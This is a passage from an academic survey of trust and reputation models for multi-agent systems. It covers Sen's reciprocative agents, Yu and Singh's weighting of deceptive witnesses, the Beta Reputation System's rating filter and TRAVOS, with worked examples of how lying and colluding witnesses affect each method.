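Reciprocative agents could avoid this trade-off by telling one another which agents had not returned their help. Sen had mentioned the possibility in 1996 without testing it. In the 2000 paper, when an agent asks for help, a "believing" agent adds the balances that other agents report having with the asker to its own balance *B*, and uses the total in place of *B* in the formula. It leaves out any report from the asker, which would have an obvious reason to lie.

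Suppose *β* is 2 and a selfish agent has taken one favour from each of five agents, leaving each with a balance of −2. A sixth agent that relies only on its own experience will almost certainly help the selfish agent. If it adds the five reports, the balance is −10 and the probability that it helps falls to about 0.005, so sharing reports of five small losses protects the rest of the group.

Pooling opinions worked well as long as the selfish agents told the truth. Sen and colleagues found that a small minority of selfish agents had to make almost all their own deliveries. Reciprocative agents also did better, since they wasted less effort. In the 2002 runs, selfish agents were barely more able to exploit the others when their share of the population rose.

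But the believing agent adds reports without averaging or checking them. A witness that reports a large enough number can outweigh several honest witnesses and the agent's own experience.

### Lying alone and in concert

Two kinds of selfish agent exploit this. The table shows what each type of witness reports, using the values in the 2002 experiments.

| Witness | About an agent that has saved it 4 and received nothing in return | About an agent with which it has a zero balance |
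|---|---|---|
| Truthful agent | +4 | 0 |
| Lone liar | −4 | 0 |
| Colluding liar | −4 | +10 |

A lone liar lies about agents that have helped it, and the more an agent has helped, the worse the report. Suppose a reciprocative agent has exchanged one favour with each of ten peers, each of which reports +2. It has also helped eight lone liars, saving each of them 4, so each reports −4. The pooled balance is 20 − 32 = −12. Even a peer with only good experience of this agent will refuse to help it almost every time.

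Slander had no noticeable effect when liars were few. Reciprocative agents stopped helping each other and had to do all their own work once liars made up more than about 35% of the group in the 2000 experiments, and about 50% in the 2002 ones. Lone liars gained little, though they still got some help. Sen says his selfish agents do not maximise their own gain and that he used them to study the effect of disruptive members. The experiments with lone liars are therefore better evidence of how much harm slander can do than of how often self-interested agents would choose it.

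Colluding liars also praise one another. They can do this without communicating secretly, because each praises any agent with which it has a zero balance. Selfish agents never help, so they always have a zero balance with one another. At first the liars praise reciprocative agents too, and turn against each one only after it has helped them.

This form of lying did much more damage. Once colluding liars made up more than about 25% of the group in 2000, or 20% in 2002, they overwhelmed the believing agents. In the later runs, reciprocative agents did about 75% more work than if they had delivered only their own packets. The liars cut their workload by about half when they made up 60% of the group. Their gains began to shrink above 70%, when few agents were left to exploit.

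A rough calculation explains the halving. With 60 liars, each has 59 accomplices, whose praise totals +590. Reciprocative agents keep helping a liar until their own reported losses roughly cancel this praise. If all combinations of destinations are equally common, the helper loses about 2.4 and the owner saves 4 on an average favour, so losses of 590 correspond to savings of about 965, nearly half of 2,000.

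The calculation also shows how much the result depends on the figure of 10, which Sen chose for the experiments. Liars that reported +5 would have about half as much false credit, and the rule would also let them report +100. The thresholds of 20% and 25% are also rough guides to this set-up.

### Believing only agents that have helped

Sen and colleagues had each agent count reports only from witnesses with which it had a positive balance. Going back to private balances would have made lying useless, but it would also have let selfish agents take a few favours from everyone again. They describe the agent's trust in these witnesses as "earned" or "learned". A witness earns it by giving the agent more help than it takes, and the agent never checks whether the witness's earlier opinions were right.

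A newcomer has no positive balances, so it has no trusted witnesses. It treats others as strangers, grants some requests and learns who helps in return. It then asks for opinions from the agents that have saved it more than it has spent on them, and can use those opinions to refuse selfish agents it has never dealt with. Selfish agents never help anybody, so they never become trusted witnesses. The sum therefore excludes their slander and praise, however large the numbers they report.

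The rule worked against both kinds of liar. In Sen's 2002 experiment with 50 colluding liars among 100 agents, reciprocative agents took an average of 1,630 units of time and the liars took 1,944. Compared with working alone, the reciprocative agents saved about 18% and the liars about 3%. Raising *τ* from 0.75 to 4, which makes decisions less sensitive to cost and balance, narrowed the gap, with averages of 1,677 and 1,858. The liars' small saving came mostly from favours they received before their victims had learned whom to believe.

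The 2000 paper reports that colluding liars did even worse against this rule than lone liars. In the 2002 paper, the two kinds of liar had identical results, as the rule implies, since agents ignore everything either kind says.

### Repeated meetings

Agents need time to find helpful partners before they can use those partners' opinions. When half the group colluded, selfish agents did slightly better if each agent had only a few packets, and reciprocative agents did better beyond about 100 packets each. Sen puts this threshold at about 500 for the original rule, without shared opinions. Sharing opinions therefore shortens the period in which selfish agents do better but does not remove it. Sen accepts that selfishness is the logical choice when agents meet only once or a very few times.

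A larger population can also help selfish agents. Sen kept the number of packets at 500 per agent and raised the number of agents from 50 to 500. Reciprocative agents improved up to a population of 200 and then slowly declined, and at 500 the selfish agents outperformed them. Each reciprocative agent lost a little to each of many selfish ones and had too few tasks to make up its losses. Sen suggested a lower *β* for large groups. In the group of 100, the trust rule worked fairly well even with a high *β*, and selfish agents outperformed reciprocative ones only when *β* rose above 15.

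Dutta and Sen (2002), in *Emergence of Stable Coalitions via Negotiation of Task Exchanges*, divided jobs into three types and made each agent an expert in one, so reciprocative agents had to discover who was good at what as well as who returned favours. In a group of 100, half of them lone liars, the selfish agents spent less time on their jobs than the reciprocative agents until each agent had about 300 jobs. In another of the paper's experiments, however, reciprocative agents earned higher average savings than selfish ones with only 20 or 40 jobs each. The number of meetings reciprocative agents need to outperform selfish ones evidently depends on the task and on how one measures success.

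Sen and Sajja (2002), in *Robustness of Reputation-based Trust*, gave a method for agents that have no time to build such a history. A user choosing a service provider asks randomly chosen other users to rate providers "high" or "low", and liars always give the opposite of what they believe. If the user knows how many liars there are, it can calculate how many users to ask to make an honest majority sufficiently likely. With 10 liars among 40 users, for example, asking seven gives a 94.8% chance of an honest majority, so a user that wants 95% has to ask nine.

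In their experiments with 40 users and a 95% target, performance held up until there were about 16 liars. It also fell when users underestimated the number of liars. The method assumes that liars make up no more than half the population, because when most witnesses lie, asking more of them makes the result worse. Believing only helpful agents avoids this limit. An agent needs enough honest partners to trade favours with, but they don't have to be a majority.

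### Helpful agents that lie

Sen acknowledges that his trust rule assumes helpful agents are also honest. But he notes that an agent with a good partner may speak badly of that partner so that others leave the partner free to help it. The trust rule doesn't protect against this, because agents believe the opinions of helpful witnesses. Sen proposes learning an agent's truthfulness separately from its helpfulness, but left that for later work. Yu and Singh (2003), in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, do something similar by giving less weight to witnesses whose ratings prove wrong.

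A deceiver could also gain trust with little effort. Suppose it carries one packet one unit for a reciprocative agent already going that far. The deceiver loses 1 and the other agent saves 2. This gives the deceiver a positive balance, so the other agent will count its reports in full, just as it would if the deceiver had saved it 200. The deceiver can then report +10 for each of its selfish accomplices, cancelling ten units of the losses that honest witnesses report for each of them. To stay trusted, it only has to avoid taking more from that agent than it gives. Sen's experiments included no such agent, because all his liars refused every request for help.

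The liars also kept to one strategy throughout each experiment. In *The evolution and stability of cooperative traits*, Sen and Dutta (2002) called the fixed mix of agent types a major shortcoming of the earlier experiments, since rational agents would switch to whatever they saw working best. Among believing agents, colluding liars do well, so others would have a reason to join them. Under the trust rule, agents that lie and refuse to help lose most of the benefit of lying, so a selfish agent might start returning favours to do better. It might also learn to do just enough favours to become a trusted witness.

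## Yu and Singh: lowering the weight of witnesses whose ratings prove wrong

Sen's agents believe witnesses that have helped them, whether or not those witnesses' opinions turn out to be right. In the model that Bin Yu and Munindar Singh of North Carolina State University published in 2003, an agent asks witnesses about a stranger, deals with the stranger, and then gives less weight to each witness whose rating was wrong. This rule addresses a case Sen had left open, in which a helpful agent slanders a good partner. The slanderer loses influence with any agent that deals with the partner anyway, but it can still withhold its opinion without losing influence.

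The rule filled a gap in their previous model. In *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management*, Yu and Singh (2002) gave every witness full weight. They acknowledged that this protected agents from malicious ratings only if there were enough honest witnesses to override them.

### Three masses instead of one trust value

In both models, an agent divides a total of 1 among three masses, for "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided". The result is a belief function from the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence, in which a lack of belief in a claim does not count as belief in its opposite. A newcomer has masses of 0, 0 and 1, while a seller that cheats on every second order might have 0.5, 0.5 and 0. An agent that used a single probability for each would probably put both at 0.5, even though it has no evidence about the newcomer and a good deal about the seller.

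The agent calculates the masses from its ratings of its latest dealings with the peer, each between 0 and 1. With the thresholds in Yu and Singh's experiments, a rating of 0.5 or more counts towards "trustworthy", one of 0.1 or less towards "untrustworthy", and anything in between towards "undecided". Suppose a buyer has rated ten deliveries at 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. Six ratings count towards "trustworthy", one towards "untrustworthy" and three towards "undecided", so the masses are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

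Short records are a problem here, as they were for the honesty ratio of Schillo's group. In 2002 Yu and Singh divided by the number of dealings so far, so a single good delivery gives "trustworthy" a mass of 1. The undecided mass therefore measures mediocre service rather than lack of evidence. In 2003 they divided by the maximum record length of ten, so one good delivery contributes a more sensible 0.1. However, the masses then add up to 1 only if the agent assigns the missing 0.9 to "undecided", a step the definition omits.

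### Dempster's rule

To combine two witnesses' testimony, the agent multiplies every mass in one report by every mass in the other. A product counts toward "trustworthy" if both masses are for "trustworthy", or if one is and the other is for "undecided". The same rule holds for "untrustworthy". If both masses are for "undecided", the product counts toward "undecided". If one is for "trustworthy" and the other for "untrustworthy", they contradict each other, so the agent discards the product and scales up the rest until they add up to 1 again.

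Yu and Singh give an example in which two witnesses' reports don't conflict. One assigns 0.8 to "trustworthy", 0 to "untrustworthy" and 0.2 to uncertainty, and the other assigns 0.9, 0 and 0.1. The combined mass for "trustworthy" is 0.72 + 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.98, which is higher than either witness's own figure. If the second witness had put its 0.9 on "untrustworthy" instead, the agent would discard the product 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 as contradictory. The remaining products are 0.08 for "trustworthy", 0.18 for "untrustworthy" and 0.02 for uncertainty. Dividing each by their sum of 0.28 gives 0.29, 0.64 and 0.07.

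Dempster's rule lets a single liar decide the combined result. If a witness puts a mass of 1 on "untrustworthy", it contradicts all the mass that other witnesses put on "trustworthy", and the rule discards the products of contradictory masses. The combined result then puts all its mass on "untrustworthy", however many honest witnesses disagree, as long as they all have some doubt. If one of them is certain that the agent is trustworthy, every product is discarded and the result is undefined.

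When witnesses agree, the rule also pushes their combined belief towards an extreme. If a seller delivers six orders in ten and five honest witnesses each report 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the combined mass for "trustworthy" is 0.88. That may be reasonable if the question is whether the seller is good or bad, but it is far too high as a forecast of how often the seller delivers.

### Finding witnesses through referrals

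Schillo's group had explained how to interpret testimony, but Yu and Singh objected that the group's framework did not describe how to find witnesses. In a large electronic market, an agent may not know anyone who has dealt with the seller it is considering.

Each agent in Yu and Singh's model keeps a list of acquaintances and picks a few of them as neighbours. It records how well each acquaintance serves it and how good that acquaintance's referrals are, and from time to time it uses these records to choose new neighbours. When it wants to know about a stranger, it asks its neighbours. A neighbour that has dealt with the stranger returns its masses. A neighbour that hasn't can name a few other agents, and the agent decides which of them to contact. They may name others in turn, until the chain of referrals reaches a fixed length.

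The agent builds a graph from these referrals, which Yu and Singh also call a TrustNet. Unlike the TrustNet of Schillo's group, it records who referred the agent to whom during one enquiry about one stranger. The agent ignores referrals to anyone it has already contacted, so it does not follow cycles or count a witness twice.

Witnesses may report only their own dealings with the stranger, not opinions that include what others told them. This prevents rumours, in which one bad experience is passed on by several routes and looks like several experiences. It also avoids Schillo's problem of overlapping testimony, because Yu and Singh's witnesses each rate deals they took part in. However, a liar can still break this rule by presenting hearsay or invention as its own experience.

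### Three ways to lie

Yu and Singh modelled three kinds of deceptive witness. The table gives the rating that each reports when its true rating is *x*. The constant *α*, between 0 and 1, controls how much a witness exaggerates, and the examples use *α* = 0.1.

| Witness | Rating it gives | If *x* = 0.9 | If *x* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | *x* | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Complementary | 1 − *x* | 0.10 | 0.80 |
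| Exaggerated positive | *α* + *x* − *αx* | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Exaggerated negative | *x* − *αx* ÷ (1 − *α*) | 0.80 | 0.18 |

The last formula fails for large exaggerations. When *α* is more than 0.5, *α* ÷ (1 − *α*) is more than 1, so the witness subtracts more than the whole rating. With *α* = 0.6, a true rating of 0.9 becomes −0.45, which is below the bottom of the scale. An exact mirror image of the positive formula would be (1 − *α*)*x*, which never falls below zero. The experiments used values of *α* up to 0.3, so the fault did not affect them.

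Mild exaggeration rarely changes which mass a rating counts towards. With ratings in steps of 0.1 and *α* = 0.1, positive exaggeration moves only a rating of 0.1 across a threshold, by raising it to 0.19, and negative exaggeration moves only a rating of 0.5, by lowering it to 0.44. A complementary witness, by contrast, reports excellent service as terrible and terrible service as excellent.

### How an agent learns whom to discount

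Yu and Singh adapted a method from *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) for combining the predictions of several advisers. A learner uses the advisers to make a series of yes-or-no predictions, without knowing which of them are reliable. Each adviser starts with a weight of 1. The learner follows the side with more total weight, and when it makes a mistake, it multiplies the weight of every adviser that was wrong by a constant *β*, such as 0.5.

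The method works even if most advisers are useless. Suppose there are ten, each starting with a weight of 1, and the best one makes three mistakes. Whenever the learner is wrong, the advisers who were wrong hold at least half of the total weight, so halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total. After *M* mistakes the total is at most 10 × 0.75^*M*. But the best adviser still has a weight of at least 0.5³ = 0.125, so *M* can't exceed 15, whatever the other nine do. By comparison, Sen and Sajja's method of polling randomly chosen witnesses needed an honest majority.

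In Yu and Singh's version, an agent takes these steps:

1. It finds witnesses through referrals and gives each new one a weight *w* of 1.
2. It multiplies each witness's masses for "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" by *w* and moves what is left over to "undecided".
3. It combines the weighted masses by Dempster's rule to predict how the stranger will behave.
4. If it deals with the stranger, it rates the experience *ρ*, between 0 and 1.
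5. It converts each witness's testimony into a single probability that the stranger is trustworthy.
6. It multiplies each witness's weight by a factor that depends on how far this probability was from *ρ*.

The conversion in step 5 is

probability = (trustworthy mass + undecided mass) ÷ (1 + undecided mass)

and the factor in step 6 is

*θ* = 1 − (1 − *β*) × |probability − *ρ*|

A perfectly accurate witness has *θ* = 1 and keeps its weight. With *β* = 0.5, the worst possible error halves it.

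Suppose a seller's true quality is 0.9. An honest witness reports masses of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and a complementary liar reports 0.1, 0.9 and 0. At equal weights the two reports cancel out, and the agent predicts 0.5. The agent then buys from the seller, rates it at 0.9 and compares this rating with the reports. The liar's probability was 0.1, so *θ* = 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 and the liar's weight falls to 0.60. If it lies the same way twice more, its weight falls to 0.43 and then 0.32. If the honest witness keeps its full weight, the combined prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.81, 0.85 and then 0.87.

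One lie is therefore enough to break the tie in this example. But each agent keeps its own weights, so the liar can mislead every other agent once before that agent learns to discount it. The original algorithm's guarantee doesn't apply here, because its proof assumes that every adviser predicts every time and that the learner decides by weighted vote. Yu and Singh's witnesses change from one stranger to the next, and Dempster's rule is not a vote.

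### When truthful witnesses lose weight

The figures 0.43 and 0.32 depend on whether step 5 uses the masses the witness reported or the weighted ones from step 2, which is unclear in the paper. Yu and Singh introduce the conversion for masses "without considering the weight of the witness", and their preliminary formulas use the reported masses. But their final formula, equation 2, uses the symbols for weighted masses, and the example above follows it.

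This choice greatly affects honest witnesses. Suppose one has a weight of 0.5 and correctly reports 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Its weighted masses are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5, which convert to a probability of 0.95 ÷ 1.5 = 0.63. The agent compares this with its own rating of 0.9, concludes that the witness was off by 0.27, and cuts the weight to 0.43. The table continues the calculation for three rounds under both readings.

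| Reports so far | Liar, weighted masses | Liar, reported masses | Honest witness, weighted masses | Honest witness, reported masses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The cause is a feedback loop. A low weight moves most of a witness's testimony to "undecided", and the conversion turns fully undecided testimony into a probability of 0.5. The agent then lowers the witness's weight further because the forecast is vague, even though the agent's own weighting made it vague. As the weight approaches zero, honest witnesses and liars alike lose about a fifth of their remaining weight with each report on this seller. Even a witness whose weight has only dropped to 0.95 ends up at about 0.47 after ten perfectly accurate reports.

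Using the reported masses avoids this, and it is probably what Yu and Singh meant. In their experiments, the average weight of honest witnesses hardly changed, which fits this reading better. The result isn't conclusive, because weights fall slowly at first and the same agents may have met only a few times.

The thresholds can still make the agent lower an honest witness's weight more than a liar's. Consider a seller whose service always rates 0.6. An honest witness puts a mass of 1 on "trustworthy", because every rating is above 0.5. A complementary liar turns each 0.6 into 0.4, which counts as undecided, so its testimony converts to 0.5. If the agent uses its own rating of 0.6 as *ρ*, the honest witness is off by 0.4 and the liar by 0.1. The honest witness's weight then falls to 0.80 and the liar's to 0.95. Putting *ρ* through the same thresholds would fix this case, but Yu and Singh describe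 *ρ* only as the agent's rating.

### Weights that never recover

Since *θ* is never more than 1, a witness can't regain weight under either reading. This prevents a liar from winning back influence with a run of accurate reports, but it also means that an honest witness never recovers the weight it loses through chance errors.

Such errors are hard to avoid when service varies. Suppose a seller delivers nine in ten orders, and the agent rates each order 1 if it arrives and 0 if it doesn't. An honest witness's forecast of 0.9 is the best possible, but it is off by 0.1 after each delivery and by 0.9 after each failure. Over ten orders with one failure, even with the reported masses, the witness's weight falls to 0.95⁹ × 0.55, or about 0.35. A complementary liar's weight falls to 0.004, so the agent can still easily tell the two apart, but it also trusts the honest witness less than before.

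This would do no harm in the original algorithm. Littlestone and Warmuth compare the advisers' weights, and in the version for predictions between 0 and 1 the learner takes a weighted average. If every weight falls by the same proportion, the average stays the same. When a lone witness with a weight of 0.2 forecasts 0.9, averaging gives a prediction of 0.9. In Yu and Singh's version, most of the witness's testimony becomes undecided, and the prediction is 0.54.

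Littlestone and Warmuth also considered advisers whose quality changes over time. One variant of their algorithm stops reducing a weight once it falls below a small share of the total. An adviser that starts out poor and later becomes the best can then regain influence quickly, because the others continue to lose weight when they are wrong.

Singh later worked on a rule that lets trust in a witness rise. Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, criticised existing methods of updating trust as heuristic. In their method, an agent keeps a running count of good and bad reports from each witness and scores every new report as partly good and partly bad, according to its accuracy. A witness with two good and two bad reports has a trust value of 0.5, and one more report that is accurate and well supported raises it to nearly 0.6.

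In Wang and colleagues' later method, a report also counts for more if the witness claims more evidence for it. Suppose a provider has served the agent well ten times out of ten, but one witness had reported a single bad experience with it and another had reported a hundred. Both were wrong, but Wang and colleagues argue that the agent should punish the second more heavily because it claimed greater certainty. This discourages witnesses from outweighing honest reports by claiming to be certain, which a new witness can do at full weight in Yu and Singh's model.

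### Slander that prevents its own exposure

An agent can find out that a witness was wrong only by dealing with the seller the witness rated, and the testimony influences whether it does. False praise leads the agent into a bad deal, after which it lowers the witness's weight. But slander may lead the agent to refuse a good deal, and then it has no experience of its own to check the slander against, so the witness keeps its weight and can slander the next seller too.

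Dempster's rule makes this worse. A new witness starts with a weight of 1, so if it reports with complete certainty that a seller is untrustworthy, it overrides the other witnesses. The agent then avoids the seller, and nothing ever lowers the witness's weight. Agents could counter this by occasionally trying a seller with a bad reputation, though some of those deals would go badly. They also learn more if they dealt with the seller before asking.

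### What the experiments found

Yu and Singh simulated 100 agents that asked and answered queries. Each agent had interests and areas of expertise, and it rated an answer higher the closer it was to what the agent had wanted. Ten agents gave complementary ratings, ten exaggerated positively and ten exaggerated negatively, with *α* = 0.1 for both kinds of exaggeration. The other 70 told the truth. Agents kept records of their last ten dealings with each peer and had at most 16 acquaintances, four of them neighbours. Referral chains could be up to six steps long. Ten randomly chosen agents evaluated all the others every 500 cycles, where a cycle is one query by one agent.

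Agents became better at finding witnesses (agents with first-hand knowledge) as they gained experience. When each agent could name up to four others, the ten evaluators found about 10% of the available witnesses at the start and 50% after 15,000 cycles.

Yu and Singh measured prediction error as the gap between the probability the agent computed from all the testimony and its own rating. The error averaged 0.31 at the start, about 0.17 after 5,000 cycles, and less than 0.05 after 8,000. The number of witnesses had surprisingly little effect. At 5,000 cycles, going from one witness to six reduced the error only from 0.20 to 0.17. Yu and Singh suggested that there were too few complementary liars for the number of witnesses to matter much, and that the changes in weights had a larger effect. Dempster's rule may be another reason, since it raises the certainty of the forecast when several witnesses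 agree without making it more accurate.

The average weight of complementary liars fell from 1 to about 0.2 within 5,000 cycles, while that of honest witnesses barely changed. For negative exaggerators, Yu and Singh compared *α* values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They concluded that the method effectively detects witnesses that lie to different degrees.

A witness's weight reflects the size of its errors, so it can't distinguish mild exaggeration from an honest difference in experience. That is acceptable if the aim is a good prediction, because mild exaggeration does little damage. To identify and exclude liars, an agent would need a cut-off, and Yu and Singh didn't set one or count how many witnesses it would misclassify.

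It is also unclear how much of the fall in error came from discounting liars. Every agent started out fully undecided about every other agent, so early predictions were bound to be poor even if nobody lied. Agents also gathered experience and replaced their neighbours during the same cycles. A run with all weights fixed at 1 would have isolated the effect of the weights, but Yu and Singh report no such run. The population was also fairly easy, because only ten witnesses in a hundred told serious lies, and each lied in the same way every time. Yu and Singh acknowledged that they had assumed consistent behaviour. They expected the method to extend to witnesses that lie only to some agents or only some of the time, but they did not test this.

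### Liars that work together

Yu, Singh and Sycara, in *Developing Trust in Large-Scale Peer-to-Peer Systems*, simplified the model and tested it against colluding liars. They replaced belief functions with a single number, the witness's average rating of the stranger. The agent compares that number directly with its own rating before updating the witness's weight, so an accurate witness never loses weight because its weight is already low.

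In these experiments, the average weight of ten independent complementary liars fell to about 0.13 after each agent had made 20 queries. The average weights of negative exaggerators with *α* at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 ended at about 0.96, 0.91 and 0.86. These averages include agents that had not yet received a lie from the witness, and the weight fell much faster for agents that had. A provider's service always received a rating equal to its fixed quality, so chance variation in service never made an honest witness's rating look wrong.

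The weights of colluding liars fell more slowly, and the group deceived some agents more than once. Yu and colleagues attributed this to the good ratings that colluders gave one another. But elsewhere in the paper they describe colluders as giving *true* ratings of one another, and since these agents usually gave poor service, true ratings would have been bad ones. In that case, the colluders' weights might have fallen more slowly because part of their testimony was accurate. The experiment does not settle which explanation is right, so it is only weak evidence about groups whose members praise each other falsely, as Sen's colluders did.

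The simplified model also introduced an error. To combine ratings, the agent multiplies each by the witness's weight, adds the results and divides by the number of witnesses, so a report from a witness with a low weight is treated as a low rating, whatever it says. Suppose an honest witness with weight 1 rates a seller at 0.9 and a known liar with weight 0.13 rates it at 0.1. The prediction is (0.9 + 0.013) ÷ 2 = 0.46. This is below the 0.5 that the agent requires, so it refuses a good seller and, in Yu and colleagues' design, avoids that seller from then on. Dividing by the total weight, as in the original algorithm, would give 0.81.

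Liars can also escape a low weight by returning under a new name. New witnesses start at 1, so one whose weight has fallen to 0.13 would regain all its influence. Yu and colleagues relied on making new names hard to obtain. A newcomer has to exchange cryptographic keys with existing members, who may refuse, and a person may have to be involved. These steps slow down honest newcomers as well as liars.

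## Filtering false ratings and paying for true ones

Yu and Singh's agents learn that a rating was false by dealing with the agent it describes, so they may get a bad deal before they find out. In 2004, Andrew Whitby, Audun Jøsang and Jadwiga Indulska published a filter that instead compares each witness's ratings with everyone else's, so it can remove a lie before anyone acts on it. In 2003, Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings had tried to prevent lies by paying witnesses so that telling the truth earned more than lying. TRAVOS, a trust model from 2006, again checked opinions against outcomes, using a calculation that handles short records and inflated claims better.

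### Ratings as a beta distribution

The 2004 filter was an addition to an existing system. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, wanted a firmer statistical basis for online ratings than sites such as eBay had, which simply added up scores. In their system, traders send good and bad ratings to a central server, and the server works out how plausible each possible success rate *p* is for a given seller. It represents this by a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose height at *p* is proportional to

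*p*^(*α* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*β* − 1)

where *α* is the number of good ratings plus 1 and *β* is the number of bad ratings plus 1. A seller with no ratings has Beta(1, 1), a flat line on which every success rate is equally plausible. Each good rating multiplies the curve by *p*, which favours high success rates, and each bad one multiplies it by 1 − *p*, which favours low ones.

The mean of the curve is *α* ÷ (*α* + *β*), which matches Laplace's rule of succession. A seller with 7 good ratings and 1 bad one has Beta(8, 2) and a mean of 0.8. A seller with 79 good and 19 bad has Beta(80, 20) and the same mean, but a much narrower curve, with a standard deviation of 0.04 instead of 0.12. The honesty ratio of Schillo's group has no equivalent of this width.

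To combine ratings from several witnesses, the server adds up the good and bad ones separately. It can also give old ratings less weight by multiplying all earlier counts by a forgetting factor each time a new rating arrives. For the earlier seller that kept 40 promises and then broke 10, a factor of 0.9 reduces the count of good ratings from 40 to about 3.4 and lowers the mean from 0.79 to 0.37.

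Jøsang and Ismail also proposed discounting a witness's reports according to its own reputation. For instance, if a witness has 8 good ratings and no bad ones, its report of 8 good and 2 bad dealings counts as 3.2 good and 0.8 bad. Like Sen's trust rule, this method fails against a reliable trader that lies about others.

### Dropping raters who disagree with the group

Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska's filter drops raters whose ratings are incompatible with the group's estimate. The server forms a beta distribution from one rater's ratings alone and checks where the mean of everyone's pooled ratings falls on it. If that mean lies in an extreme tail, such as the lowest or highest 1%, the server drops the rater. It then recalculates the mean from the remaining raters and repeats the test until there is no one left to drop.

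If a rater has given a seller 9 good ratings and 1 bad one, those ratings imply Beta(10, 2). Only 1% of that distribution lies below 0.53, so the server drops the rater if the group mean is 0.4 but keeps it if the mean is 0.7. The test allows for chance because it uses the width of the distribution. If a rater has given only one rating, and it was bad, the distribution is Beta(1, 2). Its top 1% begins at 0.9, so the server drops the rater only if the group mean is above that.

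The filter works well when most raters are honest. In the following example, six raters have each dealt ten times with a seller that delivered nine times out of ten. Honest raters report 9 good dealings and 1 bad one, and liars report the reverse.

| Honest raters | Liars | Mean before filtering | Raters dropped | Mean after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.76 | The liar | 0.88 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.63 | Both liars | 0.88 |
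| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | All six | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.37 | Both honest raters | 0.12 |

With four liars, filtering makes the estimate worse, because it removes the only correct information the server had.

The majority here is determined by the number of ratings, not the number of raters. This gives some protection against a crowd of accomplices with one rating each, but it also makes them hard to detect. Suppose five honest raters have filed ten ratings each, and twenty other accounts have each filed one false bad rating. The false ratings lower the mean from 0.88 to 0.64. That is still compatible with both the honest raters' curves and the very wide curves of the twenty accounts, so the server drops nobody and keeps the false ratings.

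The filter can also remove honest raters whose experience was different. In an earlier example, a seller keeps all its promises to large customers and half of those to small ones. If eight large customers each report 10 good dealings, and two small ones each report 5 good and 5 bad, the mean is 0.89. Each small customer's curve has only 1% of its area above about 0.8, so the server drops both customers' ratings and the mean rises to 0.99. Another small buyer consulting the server then sees an almost perfect record, although its chance of getting its goods is 50%.

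### TRAVOS: checking opinions against outcomes

*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) had each agent judge witnesses against its own later experience, as Yu and Singh did. A small buyer can then learn that large customers' praise is a poor guide to how sellers will treat it, even if those customers are honest. The model was meant for organisations that pool computing resources for a particular job and may never have worked together.

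An agent using TRAVOS starts with a beta distribution from its own dealings with a provider. It measures its confidence as the share of the distribution within a chosen margin of the mean. After 9 successes and 1 failure, with a margin of 0.1, the confidence is 0.67. If this is below a set minimum, the agent asks witnesses how many successes and failures they have had with the provider, and it processes each answer as follows:

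1. It computes the mean that the witness's figures imply and notes which of five intervals this falls into: 0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4, and so on up to 1.
2. It looks up the earlier occasions when this witness gave an opinion in the same interval, about any provider, and the agent then dealt with that provider itself.
3. It forms a beta distribution from the outcomes of those dealings. The share of this distribution inside the interval is the witness's estimated accuracy, *ρ*.
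4. It pulls the witness's opinion towards the flat distribution, which represents complete ignorance, and pulls harder the lower *ρ* is.
5. It converts the result back into numbers of successes and failures, and adds these to its own.

The adjustment in step 4 is

adjusted mean = 0.5 + *ρ* × (reported mean − 0.5)

adjusted standard deviation = 0.289 + *ρ* × (reported standard deviation − 0.289)

where 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of the flat distribution. Adjusting the standard deviation cuts large claims much more than small ones. Teacy and colleagues wanted this because a witness could otherwise dominate the total simply by claiming a huge number of dealings. The table shows how many dealings the agent ends up counting when a witness reports a success rate of 90%.

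| Outcomes after similar opinions from this witness | Accuracy *ρ* | Witness claims 10 dealings | Witness claims 1,000 dealings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.20 | Counts as 0.9 | Counts as 1.5 |
| 9 successes, 1 failure | 0.68 | Counts as 4.5 | Counts as 15 |
| 1 success, 9 failures | Nearly 0 | Counts as 0 | Counts as 0 |

A new witness therefore has very little influence, whereas in Yu and Singh's model it starts at full weight. The agent also recalculates *ρ* from the whole record each time, so a witness that has been unlucky can regain influence.

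The accuracy measure has a weakness because it pools outcomes across providers. Suppose half the providers in a market succeed 90% of the time and the other half 50%. A witness that reports 70% for every provider will look accurate, since about 70% of the agent's dealings after these opinions succeed. The witness's *ρ* approaches 1, and the agent accepts its claims almost in full, however many dealings the witness invents. A deceiver could use this to hide bad providers among good ones without giving any opinion that counts against it.

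The fixed intervals can also penalise honest witnesses. If most providers in a market succeed about 80% of the time, honest opinions fall close to the boundary at 0.8. About half of the outcome distribution then lies on the wrong side, and *ρ* stays near 0.5 however much evidence the agent collects.

### Tests with liars and noise

Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with the beta reputation system and its filter in a simulated market. A consumer had to estimate the success rates of 101 providers, spread evenly from 0 to 1. It had 20 witnesses and, in this comparison, no dealings of its own with the providers. Lying witnesses reported the opposite of what they had seen, like Yu and Singh's complementary witnesses. Other runs used noisy witnesses, which added random errors to their opinions. Teacy and colleagues measured the average gap between estimated and true rates over 50 independent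 runs. A consumer that estimates 0.5 for every provider has an average error of about 0.25, and one that fully believes reversed opinions has an average error of about 0.5.

In the runs with liars, TRAVOS never had a larger error than the filter. Its error fell as the consumer gained experience with the witnesses, while the filter's stayed constant because the filter does not learn from outcomes. Both methods did better than always answering 0.5 when half of the witnesses lied, but worse when all of them lied. In that last case, TRAVOS had a smaller error than the filter.

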